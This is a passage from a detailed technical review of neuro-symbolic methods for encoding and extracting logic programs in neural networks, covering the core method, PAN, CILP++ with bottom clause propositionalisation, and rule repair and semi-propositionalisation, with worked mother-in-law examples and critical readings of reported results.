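Few programs have an encoded T_P that is a straight line. For the rest, the core method relies on a theorem that Funahashi published in 1989. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of numbers, and any tolerance ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of the function everywhere on that set. The codes form a closed and bounded set, so the theorem applies whenever the encoded T_P is continuous.

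Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda found in 2004 that the continuity of T_P is equivalent to a purely logical condition called local finiteness. T_P is locally finite if, for any input set, a finite number of the input facts determines whether a given fact is in the output. The even-number program meets this condition because even(5), for example, depends only on even(4).

The mother-in-law rule makes the output a discontinuous function of x if there are infinitely many people. Suppose we ask whether Ann is Bob's mother-in-law and the input contains no facts, so the answer is no. However many candidates we rule out for C, the daughter who links them, another one further down the list could still change the answer to yes. The facts about her can have levels as high as we like, so adding them changes x by as little as we like, while the output jumps by a fixed amount. The discontinuity comes from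 C appearing only in the body of the rule, which also made the rule hard to fit into a table. With finitely many people the discontinuity disappears, but then one unit per fact would also work.

Funahashi's theorem doesn't give the number of hidden units or their weights. Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr acknowledged this limit in their result, according to *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017).

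### Constructing the network

Bader and colleagues describe a first attempt at a construction, based on the fact that the graph of an encoded T_P often looks like a fractal. For example, the graph for the even-number program consists of two quarter-size copies of itself, one for sets that contain even(0) and one for sets that don't. An iterated function system is a list of maps that shrink the whole graph onto such copies. Applying the maps repeatedly traces out the graph, and the system is easy to turn into a recurrent network. The method works if a change in the input never changes the output by more than a fixed multiple of that change, but the user has to know an upper limit for the multiple, and the researchers had no general way to find one.

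In 2007 Bader, Hitzler, Hölldobler and Witzel published an algorithm that builds an approximating network directly from a program. Each hidden unit responds to a small region of the input, so one unit dominates the output at any point. The algorithm accepts only "covered" programs, in which every variable in a clause's body also appears in its head. This excludes the mother-in-law rule and the usual definition of "ancestor".

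Local units can also be wasteful. A network with one unit for each combination of the relevant input facts would need 2⁹ = 512 units to get the first 10 facts of the even-number program right, although a single linear unit is enough.

Bader and Witzel's prototype, Fine Blend, could also learn. In one test, they started with a network for a partly wrong program about even and odd numbers and trained it towards the correct program. Hitzler reports that the network was robust to noise and to the failure of individual units, and that it converged to the right model from random inputs. He said in the same lecture that they still needed to find suitable applications for the method.

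### Recovering the smallest propositional program

Lehmann and colleagues solved the extraction problem exactly for networks with one unit per fact. They treated the network as a black box that computes some T_P and looked for the smallest program with the same T_P.

Suppose the possible facts are smoke, heat and alarm, and the network outputs alarm whenever smoke is in the input. The naive method tries all eight input sets and writes a clause for each output fact it sees. Four of the sets contain smoke, so it produces four clauses, including `alarm ← smoke, heat`. The improved algorithm works as follows:

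1. Go through the input sets in order of size, starting with the empty set.
2. For each fact q in the network's output, check whether an existing clause for q has a body that lies entirely within the current input set.
3. If there is no such clause, add one with q as its head and the whole input set as its body.

In the example, the set {smoke} produces `alarm ← smoke`, which already covers the other three sets. The algorithm returns this one clause.

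Lehmann and colleagues proved that if some program without negation has the T_P that the network computes, exactly one such program has no redundant clauses or repeated conditions. That program is also the smallest, and their algorithm always finds it. The extracted program is sound and complete because the algorithm tests every possible input.

The shortest program that matches a network may not be unique once clauses can contain negation. Lehmann and colleagues give a network that outputs p for five of the eight possible sets of p, q and r. Two clauses, `p ← ¬p, ¬r` and `p ← p, r`, cover four of the five, leaving {q, r}. Adding either `p ← ¬p, q` or `p ← q, r` completes the program, and both resulting programs are as short as possible. Either clause could therefore be given as the reason {q, r} leads to p, and the network's behaviour provides no basis for choosing between them.

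Negation also makes it harder to find a smallest program. A greedy algorithm, which keeps adding the clause that fixes the most remaining errors, returned either five or six clauses for the same network, depending on how it broke ties. An exhaustive search through programs in order of size finds a smallest one, but takes much longer.

Even without negation, trying every input set takes over a million queries for 20 possible facts. Lehmann (2005), in *Extracting Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that a known limit on clause length reduces this number considerably. If no clause body has more than three facts, the algorithm can stop after trying the sets of size three, for a total of 1,351 queries. This shortcut works only if adding facts to the input never removes any from the output. Lehmann warns that training can destroy this property, even in a network built from a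 program without negation.

### Why this fails for first-order facts

An extractor can't try every input to a first-order core network, because there are infinitely many. Numerical precision also limits which inputs it can tell apart. With b = 4, a standard 64-bit floating-point number near 4/15 can encode only about the first 27 facts, so two programs that differ only from the 28th fact onwards would look the same. Spreading the facts over several numbers raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

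Small errors in the weights do even more damage. If training leaves the bias of the even-number unit at 0.33 instead of 1/3, an error of 1%, the unit settles at 0.264, which isn't the code of any set. The nearest code is 17/64, which decodes to "0 and 2 are even, and no other number is".

Even with perfect precision, queries could give only variable-free clauses such as `even(1) ← ¬even(0)` and `even(2) ← ¬even(1)`, and no finite list of these is equivalent to the clause with a variable. Reading the weights doesn't help either, because −1/4 and 1/3 describe the whole program and neither corresponds to a literal. Bader and colleagues saw no way to avoid such distributed representations in first-order networks, and expected them to be a major obstacle to extraction.

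Lehmann tried to bridge the gap with inductive logic programming. He turned pairs of inputs and outputs of T_P into examples and gave them to five existing ILP systems. To test the idea under ideal conditions, he computed T_P from known programs and left out the neural network. One system, CProgol, recovered the definition of addition:

`add(X, 0, X) ←`

`add(X, s(Y), s(Z)) ← add(X, Y, Z)`

However, Lehmann had told CProgol which forms the head and body could take, including where the symbol s could appear, and this revealed much of the answer. Another system, Aleph, returned six clauses for addition, three of them isolated facts.

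CProgol did worse on a simple propositional program. The original clauses for k were `k ← s, p`, `k ← f, g, e` and `k ← z, p`, and CProgol returned `k ← p` and `k ← e`. It had only positive examples, so there was little to prevent it from dropping the other conditions. Negative examples are hard to obtain because T_P computes only one inference step. With the rules `q ← p` and `r ← q`, the input {p} produces q but not r. But r follows from p in two steps, so an ILP system that treated `r ← p` as false would have to reject the correct program.

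Two years later, Hitzler said that nobody had yet attempted to extract first-order rules from a trained network.

### PAN: numbering terms instead of sets

Guillame-Bert, Broda and d'Avila Garcez (2010), in *First-order Logic Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, presented a system called PAN (Predicate Association Network) that assigns a number to each term instead of each set of facts. The numbers are whole, so they can be decoded exactly. PAN gives every symbol an index and combines numbers in pairs using the function

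E(m, n) = (m + n)(m + n + 1)/2 + n

No two pairs give the same result. If a, b and f have the indices 1, 2 and 4, the term f(a, b) has the code 775. Fixed modules in the network can decode this number into f, a and b.

Ordinary units could still combine codes in ways that make no logical sense. If three terms have the codes 1, 2 and 3, for example, a network might add the first two to produce the third. PAN therefore gives each code its own direction in a vector space, where the sum of two codes never equals a third.

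PAN handles variables with equality tests. For the mother-in-law rule, it would take the facts mother(A, C) and wife(D, B) and test whether C and D have the same code. PAN can therefore represent variables that appear only in a rule's body, which the core method's covered programs exclude. Other modules build the terms in the conclusion. Training leaves the modules unchanged and adjusts only the links that determine which tests and terms matter.

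In the largest experiment, PAN learned to tell legal from illegal chess positions with two kings and a rook. The researchers supplied the relations "less than" and "adjacent". PAN classified 91% of the remaining positions correctly after training on 100 of the 20,000, 98% after training on 200, and 100% after training on 500. In a classic ILP puzzle about which trains travel east, it correctly classified each of ten trains after training on the other nine. Ten trains are weak evidence, though, and the network needed about 2,600 hidden units for them.

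PAN also becomes slow when many facts share a predicate, because it has to try different ways of assigning facts to its input units. If a rule may use a predicate three times and the input has ten facts with that predicate, one example takes at least 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 runs.

Guillame-Bert and colleagues left rule extraction to future work. They expected to read the rules from the weights of certain units, which is plausible because the designers had fixed what each module tests. The extracted rules might still differ from those that generated the data, because PAN, like T_P, makes one inference step at a time. If the data come from "P implies Q" and "Q implies R", PAN also has to learn "P implies R" as a separate rule.

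### What makes an encoding meaningful

*A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) defines in general terms what it means for a network to encode a set of logical sentences. The definition uses the states that the network settles into, an encoding map that translates each state into the logical interpretations it stands for, and a rule for combining those interpretations. In the simplest case, the network encodes the sentences if the combined interpretations are exactly the ones that make the sentences true. The even-number unit settles into one state, 4/15, and the decoding function maps it to the program's only fixed point.

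Under this definition, a finite network with one neuron per fact can't encode sentences about an infinite domain. d'Avila Garcez and Odense report that most recent methods use a different map, in which some neurons represent the arguments of a predicate and another neuron gives its truth value. For example, a network for even numbers would take a number as input and output whether it is even. Each run evaluates only one fact, but the network can cover infinitely many facts without encoding them all in one state.

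They also point out that the proofs for core-method networks apply to the weights as the designers set them. Further training may gradually erase the program, and no theorem rules this out.

The definition is too permissive if it allows any encoding map. Every network with a stable state then encodes every consistent set of sentences, because we can declare that the stable state stands for whatever makes the sentences true. d'Avila Garcez and Odense compare this to John Searle's argument that, under a loose enough reading, the wall behind him runs the word processor WordStar. Researchers usually avoid the problem by choosing maps that respect the structure of both the network and the logic, but d'Avila Garcez and Odense say that general criteria for a good map have "yet to be produced".

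A sensible map can number the atoms in more than one order. If we had numbered even(1) first and even(0) second, the same unit would still settle at 4/15, but we would decode that value to mean that 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on are even.

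## CILP++: turning relational examples into network inputs

A simpler way around the first-order problem is to keep the network propositional and represent the relations as columns in its input table. Basilio, Zaverucha and Garcez tried this in 1998 in *Inducing Relational Concepts with Neural Networks Via the LINUS System*. LINUS, an ILP system by Lavrač and Džeroski, turns relational data into a table, passes the table to an ordinary learner and translates the result back into clauses. Basilio and colleagues used a neural network as the learner.

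In the main example, the network had to learn who is whose mother from the predicates `father`, `wife`, `son` and `daughter`. LINUS makes a column for each way of placing X and Y in a predicate. For `father`, these are father(X, X), father(X, Y), father(Y, X) and father(Y, Y), so the four predicates give 16 columns. The family has 24 members, which makes 576 ordered pairs, each with its own row. Twelve of the pairs are a mother and her child, and LINUS counts the other 564 as negative examples.

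A network with about ten hidden units learned to classify every row correctly. Basilio and colleagues extracted propositional rules from it and removed the irrelevant ones, and LINUS translated the remaining two:

`mother(X, Y) ← son(Y, X), ¬father(X, Y)`

`mother(X, Y) ← daughter(Y, X), ¬father(X, Y)`

Translating back is easy because every column is a complete literal about X and Y. The method also found correct rules for arches, card sequences and robots, although only the robot problem had a separate test set. Basilio and colleagues concede that their extraction algorithm doesn't suit large networks.

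LINUS cannot express the mother-in-law rule, because none of its columns includes C. With `mother` and `wife` as the predicates, Ann and her son-in-law Bob get the same all-false row as two strangers, so no learner could tell the two pairs apart. Lavrač and Flach call a variable like C, which occurs only in the body, a local variable (*An Extended Transformation Approach to Inductive Logic Programming*, 2001). A successor, DINUS, allows local variables that can have only one value. That covers the mother-in-law rule if every man has at most one wife, since B then determines C, but not "A is the grandmother of B if A is the mother of C and C is a parent of B", because B has two parents.

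### CILP: a trainable network built from rules

CILP++ removes this restriction. *Fast relational learning using bottom clause propositionalization with artificial neural networks* (França, Zaverucha and Garcez, 2013) combines CILP with a new way of making the table. CILP, which Garcez and Zaverucha (1999) designed for propositional rules, is the trainable version of the core-method network.

CILP keeps the core method's one hidden unit per rule, but its units have graded outputs between −1 and 1. An output of at least A_min counts as true, and an output of −A_min or less counts as false. The links from a rule's conditions have weights of W and −W instead of 1 and −1. For a rule with k conditions, the unit's threshold is

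W × (1 + A_min) × (k − 1) / 2

For a rule with two conditions, an A_min of 0.5 and a W of 5, the threshold is 3.75. If both conditions are true, the unit receives 10, which exceeds the threshold by 6.25, and its output is 0.996. If one is true and the other false, the inputs cancel and the output is −0.95. (França and colleagues print the threshold as a bias that the unit adds to its input, but the unit computes "and" only if it subtracts the threshold.) A second formula gives the smallest safe W, which is about 4.4 here. Output units work similarly but compute "or", so any one of several rules can establish the same conclusion.

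Like the core method, CILP feeds its outputs back to its inputs, and according to *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) it computes the program's least fixed point. Like KBANN, it adds weak links before training so that the network can learn new conditions. Training leaves the links from outputs to inputs unchanged.

CILP has its own decompositional extractor, which splits the trained network into small pieces and extracts rules from each. The rules are sound and complete if the network is "regular", meaning that no unit has both positive and negative outgoing links. For other networks, the extractor guarantees only soundness. Backpropagation doesn't keep a network regular, so users can't normally count on completeness.

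### Building a bottom clause

CILP++ makes the table using bottom clause propositionalisation (BCP). A bottom clause is the most specific clause that covers an example, within limits the user sets. The ILP system Progol builds one from a single positive example and uses it to limit its search for rules. BCP builds one for every example, positive or negative, and makes a column for every literal in the clauses' bodies.

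The user sets the limits with mode declarations, which list the predicates that may appear in the head and the body. For the mother-in-law problem they might be:

`head: mother_in_law(+woman, -man)`

`body, any number of times: mother(+woman, -woman)`

`body, once: wife(+woman, -man)`

A plus sign marks an input, which must be someone the algorithm has already reached. A minus sign marks an output, which can introduce someone new. A hash sign, not needed here, keeps a constant instead of replacing it with a variable. The number of times, called the recall, limits how many matching facts the algorithm collects for each input. Further declarations specify which body predicates may go with which head.

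Suppose the records say that Ann is Carol's mother, Carol is Bob's wife and Dora is Ed's wife. The positive example is mother_in_law(ann, bob). França (2012), in *Aprendizado Relacional Através do Uso de Cláusulas Mais Específicas no Sistema C-IL2P*, a master's dissertation, goes through the procedure in detail:

1. Match the example to the head. Ann becomes A and Bob becomes B. Ann is an input, so she goes on the list of people to search from.
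2. Look for facts of the form mother(ann, …). The search finds Carol, who becomes C and joins the list. Add mother(A, C) to the body.
3. Look for facts of the form wife(ann, …) and then wife(carol, …). The second search finds Bob, who is already B. Add wife(C, B).

The result is the mother-in-law rule itself:

`mother_in_law(A, B) ← mother(A, C), wife(C, B)`

The records in this example, unusually, contained only relevant facts. If they had also included facts about Ann's job, her neighbours and her other children, and the declarations had allowed them, the bottom clause would have contained those facts too.

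Variable depth is the number of passes the algorithm makes through the body declarations. Depth 1 is enough here only because `mother` comes before `wife`. If we reversed them, the algorithm would look for Ann's husband before it had found Carol, and wife(C, B) would need a second pass. Greater depth reaches people further from the original pair but can make the clause much longer.

### From clauses to 0/1 vectors

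The negative example is mother_in_law(carol, ed). Starting from Carol, the algorithm finds that she is Bob's wife. With Carol as A, Ed as B and Bob as C, the clause is

`¬mother_in_law(A, B) ← wife(A, C)`

The two clauses contain three different body literals, so the table has three columns. A cell is 1 if the example's clause contains the literal and 0 if it doesn't.

| Example | mother(A, C) | wife(C, B) | wife(A, C) | Label |
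|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carol and Ed | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The network therefore trains on the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

BCP has to name variables consistently, or the same literal might look different in two clauses. All the examples therefore share a hash table, a lookup table that assigns a letter to each constant. França explains that if A stands for Ann in one example, it stands for Ann in all of them.

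The published vectors come from starting the variable letters again at A for each example, which doesn't follow this rule. Carol is C in the first clause, so with a shared table she would also be C in the second. That clause would become `¬mother_in_law(C, D) ← wife(C, B)`, leaving only two columns and giving the vectors (1, 1) and (0, 1).

This affects what a network can learn. If letters are permanent, wife(C, B) means only "Carol is Bob's wife", and a family that wasn't in the training data would match none of the existing columns. If letters start again each time, A and B always stand for the pair in question, which is much more useful, but C is only the third person the algorithm happened to find.

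Once the table is ready, CILP++ can build some bottom clauses into the network as initial rules. These clauses come from a sample of the positive training examples, so they add no outside knowledge. They also work differently from rules in CILP, because CILP enters false conditions as −1, whereas BCP enters missing literals as 0. In the earlier calculation, one true condition and one zero give 5 − 3.75 = 1.25 and an output of 0.55, which counts as true. The hidden unit for "mother(A, C) and wife(C, B)" can therefore switch on when only one of the two literals is present.

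Long clauses can also require weights so large that the units saturate, which leaves almost no gradient for backpropagation. CILP++ scales the weights down before training and adds small random changes so that the hidden units don't all learn the same thing.

### Accuracy and speed against Aleph

França and colleagues used seven standard datasets to compare CILP++ with Aleph, an ILP system that uses Progol's algorithm by default. Mutagenesis concerns which molecules cause mutations, KRK contains chess positions with two kings and a rook, and UW-CSE describes a university computer science department. The other four concern desirable properties of Alzheimer's drugs, such as low toxicity. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation for UW-CSE and ten-fold for the rest.

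The figures below are for the version of CILP++ that did best overall when the researchers compared versions using only training data. This version starts with bottom clauses from 2.5% of the training examples.

| Dataset | BCP columns | Aleph accuracy | CILP++ accuracy | Aleph time | CILP++ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 1,115 | 80.9% | 91.7% | 8 min | 11 min |
| KRK | 60 | 99.6% | 98.3% | 11 min | 5 min |
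| UW-CSE | 430 | 84.9% | 66.2% | 46 min | 9 min |
| Alzheimer's, amine | 1,090 | 78.7% | 79.0% | 1 h 31 min | 1 h 24 min |
| Alzheimer's, acetyl | 1,363 | 69.5% | 63.6% | 8 h 6 min | 4 h 20 min |
| Alzheimer's, memory | 1,052 | 68.6% | 60.4% | 3 h 48 min | 1 h 42 min |
| Alzheimer's, toxic | 1,319 | 80.5% | 79.9% | 6 h 2 min | 3 h 5 min |

CILP++ was faster on six of the seven datasets. Aleph was significantly more accurate on four datasets and CILP++ on one, so França and colleagues are generous to CILP++ when they describe its accuracy as comparable to Aleph's.

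On UW-CSE, CILP++ scored slightly below the 66.7% that a program would get by always answering "no", since two thirds of the examples are negative. The researchers had to use depth 1 on this dataset because deeper bottom clauses grew too large, and they say this lost a lot of information. Accuracy rose as high as 93.6% after they balanced the classes, partly by generating artificial positive examples. However, they expanded the full set of 113 positives to 565. If they did this before setting test examples aside, some test examples may have been near-copies of training examples.

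The initial rules made little difference. Averaged over the seven datasets, the version in the table scored 77.0%, while a network with two hidden units and no initial rules scored 77.1%.

França and colleagues also tried early stopping, ending training once the error on a separate validation set rose more than 10% above its lowest point. This was much faster but usually less accurate. With two hidden units, the time for the toxicity data fell from over two hours to 29 minutes, and accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.5%. On the memory data, all the early-stopping versions scored between 51% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

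People often choose neural networks for their tolerance of noisy data. França tested this tolerance on two of the Alzheimer's datasets by reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels. Aleph handled the noise better, though the accuracy of the standard CILP++ network fell more slowly at the higher noise levels.

The runtimes include building, training and testing but not rule extraction. Aleph outputs a set of clauses, while CILP++ outputs a trained network, so anyone who wants rules from CILP++ has to add the extraction time. França and colleagues expected CILP's own extractor to need a lot of computation.

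### A different table, a different learner, fewer columns

RSD, another propositionalisation method, produces columns that can combine several linked literals, whereas each BCP column is a single literal. França and colleagues tried both kinds of table with the CILP++ network and the decision-tree learner C4.5. They could use only two of the datasets because the available version of RSD required a target predicate with one argument.

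| Table and learner | Mutagenesis | KRK |
|---|---|---|
| BCP with the network | 89.2% | 98.4% |
| RSD with the network | 67.6% | 72.4% |
| BCP with C4.5 | 85.4% | 98.8% |
| RSD with C4.5 | 87.8% | 96.1% |

BCP did far better than RSD with the network. With C4.5, RSD did slightly better on mutagenesis and BCP did better on KRK. RSD's columns must therefore contain most of the necessary information, since C4.5 could use it. The network could not, at least with these training settings, and on mutagenesis with RSD it barely beat the 66.5% accuracy available from always answering "yes". The experiment supports using BCP with this network, but it does not show that BCP produces a better table in general.

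C4.5's results on the BCP tables make the network look less necessary. C4.5 finished in about two minutes per dataset, while the network took ten minutes on one and five on the other. C4.5 was slightly less accurate than the network on mutagenesis and slightly more accurate on KRK, and people can read its tree without any extraction.

BCP tables are often very wide. In their survey, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues count the many irrelevant clauses that propositionalisation generates among its serious disadvantages, and Paes, Zaverucha and Garcez (2025) have since studied sampling as a way to improve BCP. In 2013, França and colleagues tried to remove columns with mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance). This method uses mutual information, which is information gain measured between any two columns. It prefers columns with a high value of

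(average mutual information with the class) / (average mutual information with one another)

They tested mRMR on the amine and toxicity data, keeping the best 50%, 25% or 10% of the columns. They report that it could remove over 90% of the columns while losing less than 2% in accuracy, except with the early-stopping network on the amine data, which lost more than 10%. Training usually took longer with fewer columns, because the network needed more passes through the data and running mRMR also took time. Removing columns mainly helps extraction, because a network with about 110 inputs is much easier to describe than one with 1,090. Changing the variable depth from 3 to 2 or 5 did not improve the results.

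mRMR scores the relevance of each column separately, so it could drop one of two columns that a rule needs together. For example, many women have daughters and many men have wives, so neither fact alone is much help in predicting whether a particular woman is a particular man's mother-in-law.

### What a column leaves out

CILP++ can't learn some rules, however many columns it has. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* says it can't learn recursive clauses, such as the usual definition of "ancestor", because the bodies of bottom clauses contain only predicates whose facts are already in the data. The same paper acknowledges that CILP++ can handle more data than the differentiable ILP system the paper introduces. According to *Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (2015), CILP++ also can't learn latent relational structures, which are useful intermediate relations that don't appear in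 the data. A relational learner could discover such a relation once, for example "C is a married daughter of A", and apply it to everyone.

A network can work on relations directly, without first converting them to a table. In *Neural Networks for Relational Data* (2019), a network built from relational random walks (chains of relations linking one object to another) outperformed an ordinary network trained on BCP columns.

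The most serious loss for rule extraction is the link between literals. In the mother-in-law clause, C has to be the same person in mother(A, C) and wife(C, B). In the table, these literals are just columns 1 and 2. If we changed the second heading to wife(D, B), training would not change, but the clause would mean that A has a daughter and B has a wife.

The network also has to learn the same rule again for each letter. Suppose Fay has two daughters: Gina, who is single, and Hana, who is married to Ivan. If the records list Gina first, she becomes C and Hana becomes D. The bottom clause for Fay and Ivan contains mother(A, C), mother(A, D) and wife(D, B), but not wife(C, B). In the three-column table above, their row would be (1, 0, 0), and a network that required a 1 in both of the first two columns would wrongly output "no". More training examples could add columns for D, but the network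 would have to learn separately that they matter, just as propositional rules have to be learned separately for each person.

Extraction can go wrong even when the network classifies every example correctly. In the small table, wife(C, B) alone separates the positive example from the negative one, so an extractor might return

`mother_in_law(A, B) ← wife(C, B)`

Applied to the table, this rule has perfect fidelity, but read as a first-order clause, it implies that everyone is the mother-in-law of every married man. The column contains a 1 for Ann and Bob only because BCP reached Carol through her mother, Ann, a step that the literal wife(C, B) doesn't record.

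França, Garcez and Zaverucha wrote in *Relational Knowledge Extraction from Attribute-Value Learners* that what a learner gains from BCP data "cannot normally be represented in first-order logic". In *Neural Relational Learning Through Semi-Propositionalization of Bottom Clauses*, França, Zaverucha and Garcez (2015) traced this to columns that have no relational meaning of their own, which rules out sound extraction. They proposed putting literals that share a local variable into a single column.

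## From propositional rules and TREPAN trees back to first-order clauses

From 2013 to 2015, França, Garcez and Zaverucha worked on extracting relational rules from BCP tables. They first tried to repair the rules after learning. Then they redesigned the columns so that each was itself a clause, and planned to run TREPAN on networks trained with them. *Generating rules with predicates, terms and variables from the pruned neural networks* (2009) had already proposed a method for obtaining rules with variables, called Gyan, which restates a pruned network as "restricted first-order predicate rules". With BCP, however, the columns are already first-order literals, and the difficulty is keeping the variables' meaning the same in the extracted rule as in the table.

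### Repairing the rules after learning

França and colleagues tested the 2013 method without a neural network. They gave BCP tables to RIPPER, a rule learner that picks conditions by information gain and adds rules until they cover the positive examples. The method would work with any learner that outputs propositional rules, so it could in principle take rules extracted from a network.

RIPPER treats the columns as unrelated attributes, and it can return a rule like this one:

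`mother_in_law(A, B) ← mother(A, C), wife(C, D), ¬father(E, F)`

Here E and F appear in no other literal. Read as logic, the last condition says that nobody is anybody's father, so a single father anywhere in the records stops the rule from ever applying. França and colleagues call such variables unconstrained and remove them in three steps:

1. Go through the body from right to left and list the variables that no other literal contains. In this rule they are E, F and D. (The printed test looks only at literals further to the left, so taken literally it would also list C in `mother(A, C)`, but the paper's own example leaves C alone.)
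2. Replace each listed variable with the constants it stood for in the training examples. Suppose two examples contained `wife(C, D)`, with D as Bob in one and Leo in the other. One example contained `father(E, F)`, with E as Hugo and F as Ivy. The body becomes `mother(A, C), (wife(C, bob) or wife(C, leo)), ¬father(hugo, ivy)`.
3. Filter the result with a modified version of T-reduce, a companion program to Aleph. It deletes literals that contain no variables, along with redundant literals, rules that cover no training example and rules that lower accuracy.

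This leaves

`mother_in_law(A, B) ← mother(A, C), (wife(C, bob) or wife(C, leo))`

França and colleagues say that allowing "or" and negation makes their rules more expressive than those of ordinary ILP systems. But the rule now requires the woman's daughter to be the wife of Bob or Leo, so if Max marries into a third family, it can't identify his mother-in-law. The variable B is also missing from the rule's body, so a woman whose daughter married Bob becomes the mother-in-law of every man in the records. The final rule printed in the paper has the same fault. The search looks for stray variables in the body but doesn't check that every variable in the head also appears in the body.

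### Testing the theorem

The replacement step relies on a theorem stating that a column is true exactly when at least one of its recorded versions is true. A recorded version fills in the column's unconstrained variables with the constants from one training example. If the theorem held, replacing a column with its recorded versions would never change what a rule derives.

A small family is enough to test it. Ann is Carol's mother, and Carol is Bob's wife. Jane is Kate's mother, and Kate is Leo's wife. For the pair Ann and Bob, the bottom clause contains `mother(A, C)` and `wife(C, B)`. For Ann and Leo, B is Leo, so Bob gets a new variable, D, and the clause contains `wife(C, D)` instead. The table below shows the two relevant columns, followed by the truth value of the expression that replaces `wife(C, D)`.

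| Pair (A, B) | Label | mother(A, C) | wife(C, D) | A daughter of A is the wife of Bob or Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob | yes | 1 | 0 | true |
| Jane, Leo | yes | 1 | 0 | true |
| Ann, Leo | no | 1 | 1 | true |
| Jane, Bob | no | 1 | 1 | true |
| Carol, Leo | no | 0 | 0 | false |

A learner could classify all five pairs correctly with

`mother_in_law(A, B) ← mother(A, C), ¬wife(C, D)`

D is unconstrained and takes the values Bob and Leo in the records. After the replacement, the rule requires a daughter who is the wife of neither man. No such daughter exists, so the rule, which was correct for every pair, now derives nothing, and the filter would discard it. In the first two rows, the column is 0 but its replacement is true, which contradicts the theorem even on the training data.

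The proof does not account for this because it never fixes which example the column describes. It relies on the fact that a column used in a rule must come from some training example, and that the constants recorded for that example make the literal true. This holds for every column in the table, so it does not show whether the column and its replacement agree for Ann and Bob.

The mismatch comes from the letters. Within one bottom clause, two letters never stand for the same person, so if B is Bob, D has to be someone else. In a first-order clause D can be anyone, including B. Writing the difference into the rule repairs it without naming anybody:

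`mother_in_law(A, B) ← mother(A, C), ¬other_husband(C, B)`

`other_husband(C, B) ← wife(C, D), D ≠ B`

This version gives the right answer for all five pairs and applies to new families. It is still a poor definition, because it makes the mother of an unmarried daughter everyone's mother-in-law, but that error comes from the learner, and the extracted rule reproduces it accurately.

### Results on the Alzheimer's data

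França and colleagues tested the method on the four Alzheimer's drug datasets with ten-fold cross-validation. The literal counts below are totals over all heads and bodies in the learned theory.

| Measure | Amine | Acetyl | Memory | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Aleph | 78.7% | 69.5% | 68.6% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy of RIPPER on the table | 73.4% | 67.8% | 65.3% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy of the extracted rules | 77.7% | 63.6% | 57.6% | 66.5% |
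| Time for Aleph | 1 h 31 min | 8 h 6 min | 3 h 48 min | 6 h 2 min |
| Time for RIPPER and extraction | 22 min | 27 min | 29 min | 21 min |
| Literals, Aleph | 36.1 | 47.3 | 45.7 | 37.9 |
| Literals, RIPPER | 30 | 20.1 | 14.4 | 35.2 |
| Literals, extracted rules | 30.4 | 18.7 | 13.8 | 18 |

Across all four datasets combined, the method was about 12 times faster than Aleph. Extraction added only two to four minutes per dataset. The theories were also shorter than Aleph's, by more than half on every dataset except amine.

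The extracted rules were significantly less accurate than RIPPER's on memory and toxicity. On the other two datasets the differences weren't significant. The paper gives no fidelity figures, but the gaps in accuracy imply that the extracted rules disagreed with RIPPER's on at least 12% of the toxicity test examples, 8% of the memory examples and 4% of the others. Rules equivalent to their propositional versions would never disagree with them.

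Part of the disagreement may come from the filter, which changes rules to improve accuracy. On toxicity it must have removed many literals, since the extracted theory has about half as many as RIPPER's. Another likely cause is that rules naming particular constants from the training data cannot match test examples that involve different ones.

França and colleagues were already working on a version of RIPPER that obeys the mode declarations, so that it wouldn't produce stray variables. Two years later they changed the columns instead.

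### Turning each column into a clause

Lavrač and Flach argued in 2001 that simple propositional rule learners can solve even complex relational tasks if enough effort goes into constructing the features. They also showed how to divide a clause into features that make sense on their own. Two body literals belong to the same feature if they share a local variable (one that occurs only in the body) or are connected by a chain of literals that do. In `mother(A, C), mother(C, D), wife(D, B)`, all three literals form one feature because the middle one shares C with the first and D with the last.

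França and colleagues applied this division to bottom clauses in March 2015, under the name semi-propositionalisation. Their example is a bottom clause with four literals:

`mother_in_law(A, B) ← parent(A, C), wife(C, B), wife(A, D), brother(B, D)`

The first two literals share C and the last two share D. No local variable connects the pairs, so the clause splits into two features. The first, L1, holds if A has a daughter who is B's wife:

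`L1(A, B) ← parent(A, C), wife(C, B)`

The second, L2, holds if A's husband is B's brother:

`L2(A, B) ← wife(A, D), brother(B, D)`

The original clause is now `mother_in_law(A, B) ← L1(A, B), L2(A, B)`, and the network has two inputs instead of the four that BCP would produce.

This rewriting is exact because "some C and some D exist such that the first pair holds of C and the second of D" means the same as "some C exists for which the first pair holds, and some D exists for which the second holds". Splitting L1 itself would change the meaning because it would lose the link through C, as BCP's one-literal columns do.

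Semi-propositionalisation also reduced the number of columns on the Alzheimer's datasets:

| Dataset | Columns, BCP | Columns, new method | Accuracy, BCP | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amine | 721 | 716 | 78.82% | 81.72% |
| Acetyl | 875 | 644 | 65.34% | 67.98% |
| Memory | 856 | 567 | 67.41% | 70.11% |
| Toxicity | 799 | 618 | 80.5% | 80.44% |

The reduction ranges from under 1% on amine to 34% on memory. Runtimes were slightly shorter on all four datasets, at 17 to 23 minutes. França and colleagues claim only that the two methods are comparable in accuracy and speed. Their caution is justified, because something is wrong with the figures for BCP. Its four runtimes match those of RIPPER in the 2013 paper to the second, and its four standard deviations match those of Aleph. A separate experiment with a neural network is very unlikely to reproduce both, so at least some of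 the baseline was probably copied from the wrong rows. The accuracy gains are therefore too uncertain to count in favour of the new columns.

### When a column and its clause disagree

A rule over L1 and L2 translates back correctly only if each column holds the truth value of its clause. The paper describes a slightly different condition, in which an input is active only if the example's bottom clause contains all the feature's literals.

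In the small family above, Ann and Leo's bottom clause produces the feature

`M(A, B) ← mother(A, C), wife(C, D)`

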